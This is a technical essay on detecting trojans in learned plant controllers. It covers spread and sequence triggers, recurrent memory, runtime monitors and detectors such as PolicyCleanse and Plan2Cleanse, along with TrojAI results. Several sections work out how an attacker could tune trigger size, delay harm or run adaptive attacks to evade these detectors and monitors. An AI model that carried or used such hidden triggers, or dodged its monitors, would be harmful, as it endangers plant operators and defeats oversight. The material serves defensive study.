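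A good fallback makes false alarms much less disruptive. If each alarm switches the tank to the old controller for an hour, one false alarm a day reduces the learned controller's operating time by about 4%. A plant that has to shut down after every alarm would need a much higher threshold.

Simplex monitors normally switch when the plant approaches danger, whether or not a command looks strange. Suppose the tank's valve takes ten seconds to close and the monitor checks the level once a second. A fully open valve could raise the level by at most about 0.023 before it closed far enough to stop the rise. Switching at a level of 0.87 would therefore keep the level below 0.9, whatever the trigger was. This rule needs no model of normal commands, but it doesn't protect the valve from wear. Using both rules makes sense, with the residual as an early warning and the level as a backstop.

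Both rules fail if the attacker can falsify the monitor's readings. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines when a monitor with corrupted measurements can still evaluate its switching condition. An attacker who triggers a trojan by altering sensor data may also be able to alter it to hide a rising level. For the tank, a separate level switch wired directly to the valve's shut-off would prevent this.

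Returning control to the learned controller is harder with a trojan than with an ordinary fault. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) returns control once the plant is well inside the region where the fallback can stabilise it, which stops the system from switching back and forth at the edge. But on a hot day, the tank's trigger may still be present when the level is back at 0.5. The learned controller would then open the valve again, the monitor would switch back to the fallback, and the cycle could repeat all afternoon. After a large residual, keeping the fallback running until an engineer has investigated is safer.

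The readings from just before the alarm are the best available clue to the trigger. The engineer can replay them through the controller in an independent simulator, changing one reading at a time to see which ones matter. If slightly lowering the outdoor temperature reading makes the strange command disappear, a worn sensor probably didn't cause the alarm. SHINE, too, needs records of failed runs to reconstruct a trigger.

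If the investigation finds an innocent cause, the owner can return control and make the monitor more sensitive for a while by restarting the CUSUM at half its threshold instead of zero. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, SigmaXL, another statistics software company, reports that this reduces the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.4, if the shift is present from the restart. The average interval before a false alarm falls only from 465 samples to 430.

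## Triggers spread across many sensor readings

The tank's trigger needs three readings to fall within narrow bands. A spread trigger instead shifts many readings slightly, so that none looks unusual and only the combination activates the trojan. Six readings are too few to show the effect, so consider a larger invented plant whose controller receives 40. Let xᵢ be reading i minus its normal average, divided by its standard deviation. Suppose the trojan activates when

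S = (d₁x₁ + … + d₄₀x₄₀) / √40

exceeds a threshold c, where each dᵢ is +1 or −1. If the sensors vary independently, S has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary operation.

A trojan that required all 40 readings to fall within separate narrow bands would rarely work, because sensor noise would push some of them out. If each reading independently stayed in its band 95% of the time, all 40 would do so only 13% of the time. A trigger based on the sum of the readings tolerates noise much better because the errors partly cancel.

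### Forty sensors, each shifted by half a standard deviation

Suppose the trigger moves every reading by half a standard deviation in the direction given by dᵢ. If each sensor has an alarm set at three standard deviations, a given sensor's alarm goes off in 0.6% of triggered samples, compared with 0.3% of ordinary ones. At least one of the 40 alarms goes off in 23% of triggered samples, but also in 10% of ordinary ones. Each alarm points to a single sensor, so the staff would probably check that sensor and find nothing wrong.

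A chi-square statistic adds up the squared deviations of all the sensors, x₁² + … + x₄₀². In ordinary operation its mean is 40 and its standard deviation is √80, or about 8.9. The trigger raises the mean by 40 × 0.5² = 10, or 1.1 standard deviations. Summing the statistic over ten independent samples increases this shift to 3.5 standard deviations. A monitor given the direction d could calculate S, which shifts by 0.5 × √40, or 3.2 standard deviations, in one sample.

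Ten samples help more if the monitor averages each sensor's readings before squaring them. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √10 but leaves the shift unchanged, so the chi-square statistic moves by 11.2 standard deviations. The table gives the calculated share of triggered cases each test would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary cases.

| Test | One sample | Ten independent samples |
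|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation of any one sensor | 3% | 53%, using averages |
| Chi-square, adding up the samples | 11% | 82% |
| Chi-square, averaging each sensor first | 11% | Over 99.9% |
| Known direction | 80% | Nearly 100% |

At one decision a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means 864 false alarms a day. If the owner accepts only one false alarm a day, even the known-direction test catches just 14% of single samples, and the chi-square test catches about 0.1%. A chi-square test on ten-sample averages still catches about 99.9%.

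The averages help only if the samples are independent. Ten temperatures taken a second apart are almost the same number, so the owner may have to wait minutes or hours for ten independent ones, which is too long if the trojan can flood a tank in 100 seconds.

### Reliable activation needs a larger shift

The half-deviation trigger would work poorly for the attacker. If c is 3.2 and the sensors are sampled once a second, ordinary noise activates the trojan nearly 70 times a day, and the trigger activates it in only half of the samples where it is present. The owner would probably notice the valve misbehaving during acceptance tests.

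To limit accidental activations to about one a year, c must be about 5.4. For the trigger to work in 99% of samples, it must then move S by 7.7, which requires shifting every reading by 1.2 standard deviations. A chi-square test set to one false alarm a day would catch about 70% of these samples, compared with 0.2% for separate sensor alarms with the same total false-alarm rate. An attacker who needs the trojan to activate only occasionally could use a smaller shift.

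The TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues also suggests, based on an analysis of classifiers, that a reliable trigger is easier to detect. The analysis relates detectability to the distance between the functions that a trojaned network and a clean one learn. A trigger that still works after small disturbances affects more inputs, which increases this distance.

An attacker who replaces the readings, instead of adding a shift to them, doesn't have to overcome their normal variation. Smaller deviations are then enough to activate the trojan, and the chi-square test may miss them. However, 40 sensors that suddenly stop fluctuating are suspicious, so the monitor should also check for readings that vary too little.

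### Correlated sensors

Sensor readings in a real plant are correlated. On a hot day, most of the temperatures rise together, and two flow meters on the same pipe should always agree. A trigger spread across many sensors is easier to detect when it breaks these relationships.

The projection that Bharti and colleagues use to filter out triggers, which is based on principal component analysis, can also measure this. If the columns of a matrix V are the few directions in which clean readings vary most, the residual of a new observation x is the part that the projection removes:

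Q = ‖x − VVᵀx‖².

Suppose all 40 sensors follow one common cause, such as the weather, and any two have a correlation of 0.9. The table compares two triggers that each shift every reading by half a standard deviation.

| Trigger | Movement along the trigger's direction | Movement of the residual Q |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 readings rise | 0.5 standard deviations | None |
| 20 readings rise and 20 fall | 10 standard deviations | 11.3 standard deviations |

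If a trigger raises half the readings and lowers the other half, it creates a pattern that weather would not produce, and Q detects it from a single sample. If it instead raises all of them, the readings look like those from a slightly warm day, and even a monitor that knew the trigger's direction could hardly tell the difference.

But slightly warm days are common, so a trojan triggered at that point would be active about 30% of the time. To make the trigger as rare as one sample in 1,000, the attacker would have to move every reading by nearly three standard deviations, which would start to set off ordinary sensor alarms.

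Most plants have several common causes, such as weather, demand and raw material quality. A rare combination of these can leave every reading near its normal value and every physical relation intact, so Q doesn't respond to such an in-distribution trigger. The owner can also measure how unusual the combination is by squaring the movement along each stored direction, dividing by the normal variance along that direction, and adding the results. This catches combinations that are far from anything in the logs, but it also flags legitimate rare ones.

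The residual also has practical problems. Describing the relations among 40 sensors requires estimating 820 variances and covariances, so the owner needs long logs that cover all normal operating conditions. Ordinary faults can also raise Q. A clogged heat exchanger, for example, changes the relation between the temperatures on either side of it. Principal components describe only linear relations, which is why Uddin and colleagues' residual alarm failed on triggers that overlapped normal variation.

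### How spread triggers affect other detectors

Trigger inversion with its usual penalty for each replaced reading would not find the attacker's trigger on the 40-sensor plant. Reese and colleagues list this as a general limitation, since the method assumes that a trigger is consistent and small in the network's feature space. If the sensors can report values up to five standard deviations from normal, setting seven of them to their limits also activates the trojan. The search would find that kind of combination instead, and the inspector might dismiss it as poor behaviour at extreme readings.

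The inspector can instead penalise the sum of the squared shifts, with each shift measured in standard deviations. Moving all 40 readings a little then activates the trojan with the smallest penalty. But many small changes can also add up in a clean controller. If a clean controller changes a valve's opening by only 0.02 per standard deviation of each reading, shifting all 40 readings by half a standard deviation in the worst directions changes the opening by 0.4.

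One way to distinguish the two is to apply half the shift. The clean controller's command should change by about half as much, while a trojan should have almost no effect until S approaches its threshold. This test also needs clean controllers as a baseline, because they can switch abruptly too.

Derivatives have a similar problem, because each reading's derivative is only about one sixth of the slope along the trigger's direction. An engineer looking for one reading with a sharp effect on the valve may therefore see 40 moderate effects. The engineer can recover the full slope by taking the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives, provided the samples are near the trigger.

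**Methods that split the inputs into boxes** have many more boxes to check when a trigger spreads across many readings. Halving the ranges of three readings produces eight boxes, but halving all 40 produces about a trillion. The trigger region also cuts diagonally across the boxes, so narrowing one reading at a time does little to isolate it. Schwan and colleagues' method for bounding the distance from a trusted controller splits on the network's units instead, so it may work better on a small network with many sensors.

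Random queries work well against this kind of trigger. If the buyer draws each reading uniformly from within three standard deviations of normal, S exceeds 5.4 about once in 1,200 queries. Around 3,700 queries would have a 95% chance of activating the trojan, compared with 374,000 for the tank's three narrow bands. The trigger's tolerance for noise makes it reliable but also easier to hit by chance. A trojan that also checked other conditions would take more queries to find.

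Activation monitoring may work slightly better than watching the sensors. The network has to compute something like S to respond to the trigger, and one of its internal units may do so almost directly. The inspector doesn't know which unit that is, so they have to watch all of them. With 256 units and a total false-alarm rate of 1%, activation monitoring would catch about 17% of single samples in the half-deviation example, compared with 11% for the chi-square test.

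**Command monitoring** doesn't depend on the trigger's shape. If a valve opens fully when the reference controller expects 0.3, the residual is the same whether three sensor readings caused it or 40. *BehaviorGuard* similarly argues for watching a policy's outputs, because complex triggers undermine methods that try to reconstruct them. For an owner worried about spread triggers, a good reference controller would probably help more than additional sensor alarms.

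### Evidence from malware classifiers

The most closely related measurements come from two TrojAI rounds on malware. The networks in these rounds were classifiers that did not run in a closed loop or output continuous commands, but their triggers could change many inputs at once.

In the PDF round, small networks with two to seven layers labelled files as malicious or benign using 135 numerical features, such as the page count and the number of JavaScript objects. Each trigger set 3 to 30 of these features to chosen values, so the largest covered 22% of the input. The test team kept only altered feature lists that could correspond to a valid PDF file.

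| Detector in the PDF round | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on histograms of weights and eigenvalues | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Network trained on the raw weights | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Network trained on weight gradients at candidate triggered inputs | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Input attribution, which measures how much each feature affects the output | Up to 0.99 | – |
| Classifier trained on simple weight statistics | 0.99 | 0.15 |

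Weight analysis produced both the highest and the lowest score, so the table doesn't show that one approach is best. Reese and colleagues suggest that the histograms may have captured too little information, and that the assumption behind their detector, that layers are interchangeable, may be wrong. Still, the results show that a trigger covering dozens of inputs can leave clear traces in a small network.

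They are still weak evidence about the 40-sensor plant. The PDF triggers replaced features with fixed values, often ones that were rare in the data, whereas a spread trigger changes each reading slightly. The test team also chose features that strongly influenced the network, so the triggers weren't subtle even when they covered many features. The scores combine all trigger sizes, so they don't show whether a 30-feature trigger was harder to detect than a 3-feature one.

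The Android round used networks that classified apps by yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. The trigger could change only permissions and hardware components listed in the app's manifest file, which the attacker could alter easily. For this round, the test team tried an existing gradient-based detector, which had an AUC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 on Combined Greedy, the attack that was hardest to detect. The two attacks that worked best as trojans were easier to detect.

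The trial was a mild form of adaptive evaluation, since the team compared existing attacks against a known detector but didn't design a new attack to evade it. Detectors submitted later did much better, with one reaching an AUC of 0.99 on the finished round. The weight-statistics method also scored 0.99 on the second malware round. The trial and the finished round may have used different networks, so the trial's 0.87 isn't directly comparable with the later 0.99.

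Detectors scored lower in the next malware round, in which networks took the first 784 bytes of internet traffic as input. The weight-statistics method had an AUC of 0.72 and a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. Another team's detector had an AUC of 0.71. The wider input may not be the reason for the lower scores, because these networks also had far more layers than the PDF ones.

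### Attacks on continuous controllers

Published attacks on continuous controllers mostly use concentrated triggers. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as setting arbitrarily chosen state variables to a fixed value, often a midpoint or the end of a range. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), 21 of the listed triggers each alter a single state variable, in tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged robot walk. The two blocks that trigger TrojAI's car are closer to a spread trigger because they affect several lidar readings, but they still leave most of the scene unchanged.

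Li and colleagues found that some choices of variable and value produced reliable trojans, while others failed completely or damaged normal performance. Their method picks the variables that most influence the policy. With one common training algorithm, the trojans succeeded 97% to 98% of the time on simulated pendulum, hopping and walking tasks. They also report that these triggers resist common methods of detection and removal.

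An owner can't infer from that claim how well a detector would handle 40 slightly shifted readings. The three tasks have only 3 to 24 state variables, and concentrating on influential ones is the opposite of spreading a trigger thinly. If some single variables make unreliable triggers even at fixed, deliberately chosen values, a policy may find it even harder to learn a trigger made of small shifts in many such variables. But this is a guess, because a sum of many weak signals can be easy for a network to use.

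Attackers may also be limited by having access to only part of the observation. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* notes that most experiments use simple settings in which the attacker controls the whole observation. The paper's own attack uses printable patterns to change only a robot's camera input, and the paper demonstrates it on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

Shifting 40 physical quantities independently would be much harder than putting up a printed pattern. An attacker could move many of them together by changing one common cause, such as the temperature of a cooling supply, but the readings would then follow the plant's normal relations. To choose each shift freely, the attacker would probably need access to the data network that carries the readings. Splitting the sensors between separate networks would limit how many readings a single break-in could alter. If an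 attacker controls only ten of the 40 readings, each of those ten has to move four times as far to produce the same change in S. The shift needed for reliable activation then rises from 1.2 standard deviations to 4.9, which would set off ordinary alarms on individual sensors.

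## Triggers that unfold over time

A sequence trigger is a pattern of readings over several time steps. Each reading may be ordinary, because only the order and timing activate the trojan. For example, a trojan might activate when the tank's supply pressure drops from 0.5 to 0.4 for ten seconds, recovers for ten seconds, then drops and recovers once more. Anyone with access to the supply line could send this 40-second signal by turning a hand valve, and the log would show only a slightly unsteady supply.

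A controller that receives only the current readings can't recognise this signal unless the plant's state still reflects it, as the liquid temperature reflects earlier inflow. Otherwise, the controller needs some record of the past.

### Windows, memory and other agents

Some controllers receive a window of the last k observations and compute

aₜ = π(oₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, oₜ).

With a 40-second window, the tank controller has 240 inputs instead of six. A sequence trigger is then a condition on those 240 inputs, and an inspector can look for it with the same inversion methods used for single-step triggers, though the search is larger. The controller retains no data older than 40 seconds.

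A recurrent network instead carries a list of numbers, its hidden state h, from one step to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ) and aₜ = g(hₜ).

These equations don't limit how far back the controller's memory can reach, so an inspector who feeds it a single observation or window of observations from a blank state may never reproduce the condition that activates the trojan.

The sequence can also consist of another agent's moves. For example, a robot may be trained to lose a game after its opponent waves an arm in a certain way. The robot still needs a window or a hidden state to recognise the moves, but the inspector can't insert the trigger directly into the sensor data, so something in the simulator has to perform it. For the tank, the other agent might be an upstream pumping station owned by another company.

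Researchers have built attacks of each kind. Chen and colleagues, who developed Plan2Cleanse, cite *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Yu and colleagues (2022), as an example of triggers made from sequences of observations. *Fox in the Henhouse*, by Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026), compares attacks and lists this one as needing access to the victim's observations, rewards and policy during training, and to its observations again when the attacker uses the trigger. A vendor automatically has the access needed during training, but the later access is harder to get unless the attacker can cause the sequence physically.

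A monitor can look for abnormal sequences, since a sequence can be abnormal even when each reading in it is normal. The two blocks that trigger the trojan in TrojAI's simulated car could be in their positions by chance at any one moment. But Ashcraft and colleagues say that a series of observations in which both blocks follow the car would almost certainly fall outside the normal distribution. Their car controllers saw only one observation at a time, so the abnormal sequence didn't affect the trojan.

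### How a network remembers a trigger

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a common recurrent design. Each number in its hidden state changes according to

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜh̃ₜ,

where h̃ₜ is a proposed new value and zₜ, the update gate, is between 0 and 1. The network computes both from the current observation and the previous hidden state. When zₜ is close to 0, the number hardly changes.

A trojan can use one such number as a switch. The gate opens at the end of the second pressure pulse, the value jumps to 1, and the gate closes again. If the gate then stays at 0.001, 74% of the value remains after 300 steps but only 3% after 3,600. At 0.0001, 70% remains after 3,600 steps, so the tank controller could receive its signal, wait an hour and then open the valve. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), another common design, stores such values in separate cells. Its output gate can keep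 a cell from affecting the commands until the gate opens.

The sensor readings are normal when the policy opens the valve, so an engineer who resets the policy's memory and replays the last minute before the alarm will see normal commands. Comparing the policy's commands during the incident with the old controller's still reveals the open valve.

Ashcraft and colleagues built Colorful Memory, a grid world with discrete actions, partly to study networks with memory. The agent sees either a ball or a key in its starting room, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the far end. Each wall square has one of six colours, chosen at random. One trigger is a pattern of three wall colours in the starting room, which is out of sight by the time the trojaned agent chooses the wrong object.

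Another trigger covers nine squares at the far end, and a third combines both patterns. For the main results, Ashcraft and colleagues selected 24 trojaned GRU agents, eight for each kind of trigger, that succeeded at both the normal and the triggered task 100% of the time. In a broader set of training runs, 242 of 360 trojaned agents reached 95% success on the triggered task. Training took hundreds of millions of steps, compared with at most five million for the simpler LavaWorld agents, but a vendor could afford that much computation.

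Memory also seems to make some trojans easier to plant. Liu and colleagues studied an attacker who can influence the victim's training only by supplying a practice opponent. As a trigger, the opponent occasionally does nothing for four steps. If the victim responds with the actions the attacker wants, the opponent lets it win points. All the victims received the last ten frames of an Atari game, and some also had an LSTM. With one training algorithm, the trigger worked 91% of the time in Boxing on victims with an LSTM and 35% on those without. The gap was smaller in Surround (83% against 67%) and Pong (48% against 34%). A buyer who doesn't need long memory could therefore ask for a controller that uses only a short window of recent observations. This would limit delayed trojans but would not rule out triggers made of short sequences.

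### How many sequences there are

If each step offers m distinguishable choices, there are mᴸ sequences of length L. In Surround, each player has five actions, so an opponent has 625 four-step sequences and 390,625 eight-step ones. Continuous commands make the number far larger. A simulated ant robot takes eight commands at each step, and even if each command were limited to a high and a low value, there would be about 10⁶⁰ sequences of 25 steps.

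The attacker may still choose a simple trigger. Liu and colleagues used four steps of inactivity, and in the robot games that BIRD and SHINE used, the trigger was also an opponent standing still for a few steps. It makes sense to try standing still, constant commands and simple alternations before a larger search.

In Colorful Memory, the three-square trigger has 216 possible patterns, so it appears by chance in about one ordinary rollout in 216. A thousand ordinary rollouts would contain about five examples, and an inspector who compared the failures would see the same three colours in each. The nine-square trigger has 6⁹, or 10,077,696, possible patterns, so it would take 30 million rollouts to have a 95% chance of hitting it at random. The combined trigger has about 2.2 billion possible patterns.

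These figures assume that only the exact pattern activates the trojan. Ashcraft and colleagues found that their trojaned agents often misbehaved in response to similar patterns too, and they had to add training rollouts with near misses to reduce this. If a nine-square trojan also responded when any one square had the wrong colour, 46 patterns would activate it, and about 660,000 random rollouts would be enough. A trojan is therefore easier to find with random rollouts if the attacker skips the extra training.

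Suppose the tank has a recurrent controller with a trojan, and the trigger is a particular pattern of high and low pressure over 20 ten-second intervals. There are about a million possible patterns. In a simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second, testing random patterns one at a time takes 17 hours to reach a 95% chance of finding the trigger. If the trojan waits an hour before acting, each test has to run longer and the total grows to two weeks.

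One long signal can contain every pattern, because each new interval completes another group of 20. Such a signal, called a de Bruijn sequence, would last about 10.5 million simulated seconds here, or 17 minutes of computing, plus the waiting time at the end. This is a proposal, and it works only if the inspector guesses the interval correctly and the trojan responds to its pattern in the middle of a longer signal.

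### PolicyCleanse

*BACKDOORL* (2021) introduced an attack triggered by a sequence of an opponent's moves. The attacker records games in which the opponent sometimes performs the trigger and the victim then fails, and games in which the opponent plays normally and the victim tries to win. An LSTM policy learns to imitate both. Guo says the trigger lasts 25 steps by default and explains that the victim should fail quickly because an LSTM has limited memory for the planted behaviour.

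PolicyCleanse, Guo's detector, takes advantage of that quick failure. It needs to run the suspect agent in its environment and observe its rewards, but it doesn't need the weights or a value network. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the suspect and create a new opponent with its own small network.
2. Let the opponent act for N steps, 40 for ants and 10 for humanoids. At each step, reward it with the negative of the suspect's reward.
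3. Make the opponent stand by for 50 steps and add up the suspect's losses. This phase shows whether the suspect keeps failing after the provocation has ended.
4. Give the opponent a large bonus if the losses exceed a threshold, or a large penalty if they don't. For humanoids, the test is whether the suspect falls.
5. Update the opponent with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and repeat.
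6. Run the whole search from several random starting conditions, and flag the suspect if any search finds a trigger.

For ants, the threshold comes from 500 runs against an inactive opponent. If R is the suspect's total loss in each run, the threshold is

median(R) + 4 × 1.4826 × median(|R − median(R)|),

which is about four standard deviations above the typical loss if the losses follow a normal distribution.

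Guo tested PolicyCleanse on 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents in each of four simulated robot games with continuous actions. The ants have eight commands and the humanoids have 17. Within 2,000 training iterations, at least 11.6% of searches on trojaned ants and 36.6% on trojaned humanoids found a trigger, while no search on a clean agent did. By combining searches, PolicyCleanse classified every agent correctly. A search of 2,500 iterations took about six hours on one graphics card.

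The number of searches an inspector needs is less clear. Guo reports that three random starts were enough to detect all the trojans. If each search had an 11.6% chance of finding the trojan, at least one of three independent searches would succeed 31% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance would take 25 searches. The lowest success rates probably came from weaker trojans that made the agent stand still or move at random, so an inspector who doesn't know the kind of trojan should plan for more than three searches.

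The false-alarm result is also limited because all the trojaned agents used LSTMs, while the clean agents in three of the four games had no memory. Clean recurrent agents might be easier to confuse, and only the fourth game, a form of sumo wrestling, tested this. In that game, the trojaned agents were so sensitive to unusual moves that an untrained opponent could often trigger them, which made detection easy.

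On the tank, the opponent would be a network that controls the supply pressure. It could harm any controller by cutting off the supply, but the standby phase restores normal pressure. After a 60-second cut, a clean controller needs about six seconds to bring the level back above 0.4. If controllers earn a point for each second between 0.4 and 0.6, the clean one loses six of 50 points, while a trojan that holds the valve fully open loses 30. The threshold has to lie between those losses. If every ordinary run earned all 50 points, Guo's formula would flag the loss of a single point. Clean controllers would give a better baseline.

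### Plan2Cleanse

Plan2Cleanse doesn't train an opponent. It builds a tree in which each branch is a possible move by the opponent and each node is the state that follows. To add a branch, it either picks a move at random or picks one close to the most damaging move tried so far from that state. "Close" means closer to that move than to any other already in the tree. It then simulates the result and updates the move's estimated damage:

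Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the suspect's loss at this step, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor. The maximum covers the moves already tried from s′, so a damaging discovery deep in the tree raises the score of every move that leads to it.

Chen and colleagues trained ten trojaned policies per environment and ran up to 1,000 episodes from each of 500 random starts. The table gives the share of searches that found a trigger. In the mobile-phone network, a malicious phone sends a sequence of false signal measurements, and some trojans respond to it more reliably than others.

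| Search | Ant | Humanoid | Network, reliable trojan | Network, moderate | Network, rarely responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 59% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| PolicyCleanse | 60% | 61% | 95% | 48% | 12% |
| Plan2Cleanse | 95% | 99.7% | 94% | 91% | 74% |

Plan2Cleanse averaged 46 simulator steps per trigger for the humanoid, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. For the ant, they averaged 384 and 1,296. The humanoid result is more convincing because random moves set off the ant's trojan almost as often as PolicyCleanse did. PolicyCleanse does better with a larger budget. Chen and colleagues say its original results show about 80% for the humanoid after 3,000 episodes.

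These rates are per search, not per controller, and all the humanoid searches examined the same ten policies. The check on clean models found no triggers, but it appears to have used only one model per environment. Another test, with random noise added to the rewards, produced no false positives in 100,000 episodes, but it also gives little information about how much clean controllers vary.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it from different random starts. This helps if the search missed the trigger by chance, but not if even a successful trigger produces no loss during the simulation.

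### Delayed harm and unchanged return

Guo tested an adaptive attack that shows how easily a trojan can avoid a return-based search. The attacker chose a target reward for the triggered agent, trained a trojan to meet it and ran PolicyCleanse on the result. If PolicyCleanse found a trigger within 5,000 iterations, the attacker raised the target to make the failure milder. If it found nothing, the attacker lowered the target to make the failure worse. Each round halved the remaining range of targets. After 10 to 13 rounds in each of the four games, the attacker had a trojan that PolicyCleanse missed.

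The evasion reduced the attack's success by more than 19.6% in every game, and in three of the four, the trojaned agents failed hardly more often than clean ones. They also took 14% to 59% longer to fail. Guo concludes that attackers would have little reason to use this evasion, partly because a person could notice a slow failure and take over.

That argument is weaker for a plant, because a game ends within minutes but a tank runs all night, and a slow rise in its level can cause the same flood as a fast one. The next table lists four tank trojans with the same pressure trigger. In each example, the search has already found the right pulses, the level starts at 0.5, and the controller earns one point for each second that the level is between 0.4 and 0.6.

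| What the trojan does | Points in the first 50 seconds | When the return starts to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the valve fully at once | 20 | After 20 seconds |
| Holds the valve at 0.4 | 50 | After 140 seconds |
| Opens the valve fully an hour later | 50 | After 3,620 seconds |
| Moves the valve back and forth until it wears out | 50 | Only when the valve jams |

PolicyCleanse would detect only the first trojan with its standard 50-second standby phase, and Plan2Cleanse would do no better with a simulation of the same length. The inspector can extend the standby phase and the simulation to 3,700 seconds to detect the second and third trojans, but each attempt then takes dozens of times longer. Plan2Cleanse also discounts later losses by a factor of γ per step. With γ = 0.995, a loss 3,600 steps away would count for about 15 billionths of its size, so the inspector would have to set γ to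 1.

Plan2Cleanse can find triggers even when rewards are sparse. In one test, Chen and colleagues rewarded the agent only for winning or losing at the end of each game, and the method found triggers in nearly all searches. However, those rollouts ran to the end of the game. A rollout that stopped before the tank trojan acted would contain no loss to find.

The defender can't detect the valve-wearing trojan before the valve jams, however long they wait. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the reward with a score for the outcome the defender wants to avoid, as they did for falls and lost phone connections. For the tank, the score could count valve movements, but the defender would have to anticipate valve wear to choose that score.

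A more general option is to score each step by the difference between the suspect policy's command and the old controller's. The search would then detect the trojan that wears out the valve almost immediately. It would still detect the delayed trojan only after an hour, because that trojan's commands are normal until then. Neither paper tested this score. *BehaviorGuard*, which also monitors a policy's outputs, restored most of the performance lost to sequence triggers in games.

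### Checking the memory itself

An inspector who can read or reset a controller's memory can sometimes detect a trojan before it does harm. The checks below are proposals that neither PolicyCleanse nor Plan2Cleanse includes, and the tank figures come from calculations.

To compare hidden states, the inspector feeds the controller the pressure pulses followed by ten minutes of recorded ordinary readings, then resets it and repeats the test with steady pressure in place of the pulses. Since the last ten minutes of input are identical, any difference between the two final hidden states must come from the earlier pressure readings. In a controller without long memory, the difference should fade. If a trojan is waiting to act, at least one number in the hidden state will stay different, and the inspector can advance the simulation to see what the controller does.

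This could replace an hour of waiting with ten minutes, but the inspector still has to find the pulses first and needs access to the hidden state. A lasting difference in that state isn't proof of a trojan, because clean controllers may need memory too. Every working Colorful Memory agent has to remember whether it saw a ball or a key, and a tank controller may keep a running total of past errors, as a PID controller does. Comparing several clean recurrent controllers would show how much lasting memory the task requires.

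The owner can reset the policy's memory by returning the hidden state to its starting value at regular intervals. A reset every ten minutes would erase the signal long before a one-hour delay ended. A trojan that acts at once requires a much shorter interval. With a reset every 60 seconds, the 40-second trigger has to fit between two resets, which leaves at most 20 seconds of harm. That raises the level from 0.5 to 0.6. The attacker could repeat the pulses after each reset, so the intervals should vary unpredictably.

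Resets also erase useful memory. A Colorful Memory agent that lost its memory halfway down the corridor would have to guess, and would be right only about half the time. A less disruptive option is to leave the main controller alone and run a second copy beside it. Every minute, the monitor resets the second copy and feeds it only the last 60 seconds of readings. If the two copies then give very different commands, the cause must be older than 60 seconds. This comparison would expose the delayed trojan as soon as it opened the valve, but would miss a trojan that acted immediately after the pulses, because both copies would have seen them.

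**Replaying logs with segments replaced.** After an alarm, the engineer can replay the log from the last restart and check that the strange command reappears. The engineer can then replace part of the log with ordinary readings and replay it again. Replacing a segment is better than cutting it out, because a cut changes the timing.

Suppose the log covers the hour before the valve opened. The engineer replaces all the readings before a chosen moment, and the valve still opens as long as that moment comes before the pulses. By halving the interval each time, the engineer can locate the start of the trigger to the nearest second in about 12 replays. Another 12 replays locate its end, with the readings after a chosen moment replaced instead. If the replays run at 1,000 readings a second, all 24 take less than two minutes. Yuan and colleagues tested a related idea in SHINE, which looks for the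 time steps that best explain failed rollouts. Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce SHINE's published Atari results, even with the official code and help from its first author.

Replay works only if the engineer knows what was in the controller's memory at the start of the log. If the controller has been running for a month, the signal could have arrived at any time in that month. Saving the hidden state every hour would solve this and take little storage, since the larger Colorful Memory networks keep only 512 numbers in memory. The owner of a sealed program can't do this unless the vendor provides a way to save and restore its memory, a feature worth requiring before purchase.
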